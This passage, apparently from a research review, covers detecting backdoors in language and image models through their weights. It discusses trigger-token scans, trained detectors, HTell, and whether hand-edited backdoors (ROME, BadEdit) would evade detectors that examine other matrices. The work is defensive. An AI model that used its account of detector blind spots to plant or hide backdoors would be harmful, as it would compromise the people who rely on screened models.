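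The scan covers five of the first nine layers, takes each token's highest score, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar fixed these rules in writing before running the main test. The scan succeeded on all 14 backdoors, eight in SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, and six in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. The training data also contained decoys with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would often have returned a decoy.

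The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task as the suspect, but they should be of a similar strength. When Khilar used the score as a simple alarm, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a much lower learning rate than the others. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed these false alarms.

All the evidence comes from the capital-cities task, with the trigger in one of every eight training examples. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, and the highest-ranked trigger token placed between 370th and 666th. It is unknown whether the full method works at that size. Lelle's results are a reason to doubt it, and attackers who suppress the statistic during training are a separate problem.

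The scan detects a trace of the trigger in weights that the backdoor doesn't need. In one model, it still returned the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor. Similarly, Lelle found that the matrices that poisoning changed most in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were not the ones on which the backdoor depended most.

### Whether a direct edit would leave the same marks

A trained detector can recognize backdoors whose triggers it has never seen. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which the linear classifier was trained on models with one kind of trigger, a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested on models with the other. With sorting, its AUC reached 0.99. The patterns it learned therefore seem to come more from the poisoning process than from any particular trigger. This is encouraging for defenders facing new triggers, but not for those facing backdoors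 inserted by hand rather than through training.

Each training step on poisoned data adjusts nearly all the weights. In Lelle's smaller model, for example, the updates to the MLP matrices were on average 2–3% larger in poisoned adapters than in clean ones. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, edited so few neurons that averages, histograms and sorted lists of the weights would hardly change. A linear classifier on unsorted weights may have no consistent shift to learn, because each attacker can choose different neurons.

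TrojAI did not test weight detectors on hand-crafted backdoors. Its final report explains how to install backdoors by editing a language model's weights, and one of its evaluation teams included Keltin Grimes and Marco Christiani, who worked on Concept-ROT. But all the rounds described in the report used backdoors that came from training.

The largest study to include direct weight edits tested HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last part of an image classifier. Yu and colleagues ran it on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, with 21 kinds of attack. Most of the attacks involved training, but some changed parameters directly, including attacks that flip a few bits in a stored model. HTell detected 99% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. The detection rate is an average over all the attacks, so HTell could have done poorly on an attack used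 in only a few of the models.

The success of HTell, and of DFBScanner on data-free backdoors, suggests that a detector is likely to transfer if it looks for a class that the end of the network favours too strongly. Many attackers need this effect, whether they train the backdoor or write it by hand. A team at the University of California, San Diego, used the same idea in TrojAI by adding up the last-layer weights for each class and looking for an outlier. The method doesn't have to learn what poisoning looks like, although labelled models help to set its threshold. But it assumes that the backdoor works through the last layer and favours one class, so it doesn't apply to most backdoors in language models.

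False alarms matter more outside these experiments, since about half of TrojAI's models had backdoors and the share in a public repository is presumably tiny. If 10 models out of 10,000 had backdoors, a detector with HTell's error rates would probably catch all 10, but would also flag about 211 clean models.

For language models, the existing detectors mostly examine different matrices from the ones that existing editing methods change. ROME and BadEdit change the second matrix of an MLP. Khilar's scan examines the matrices that receive a token's vector, and the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines attention matrices, so neither would find these edits. If a screening tool has the original model, it should therefore check the rank of the difference between each original weight matrix and its current version before applying anything learned from poisoned examples. This check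 would expose both kinds of edit.

No published study seems to have run TrojAI's classifiers or the adapter detectors on hand-edited models. The experiment would need little compute. BadEdit installs a backdoor in about two minutes, so one computer could produce 300 edited models in ten hours.
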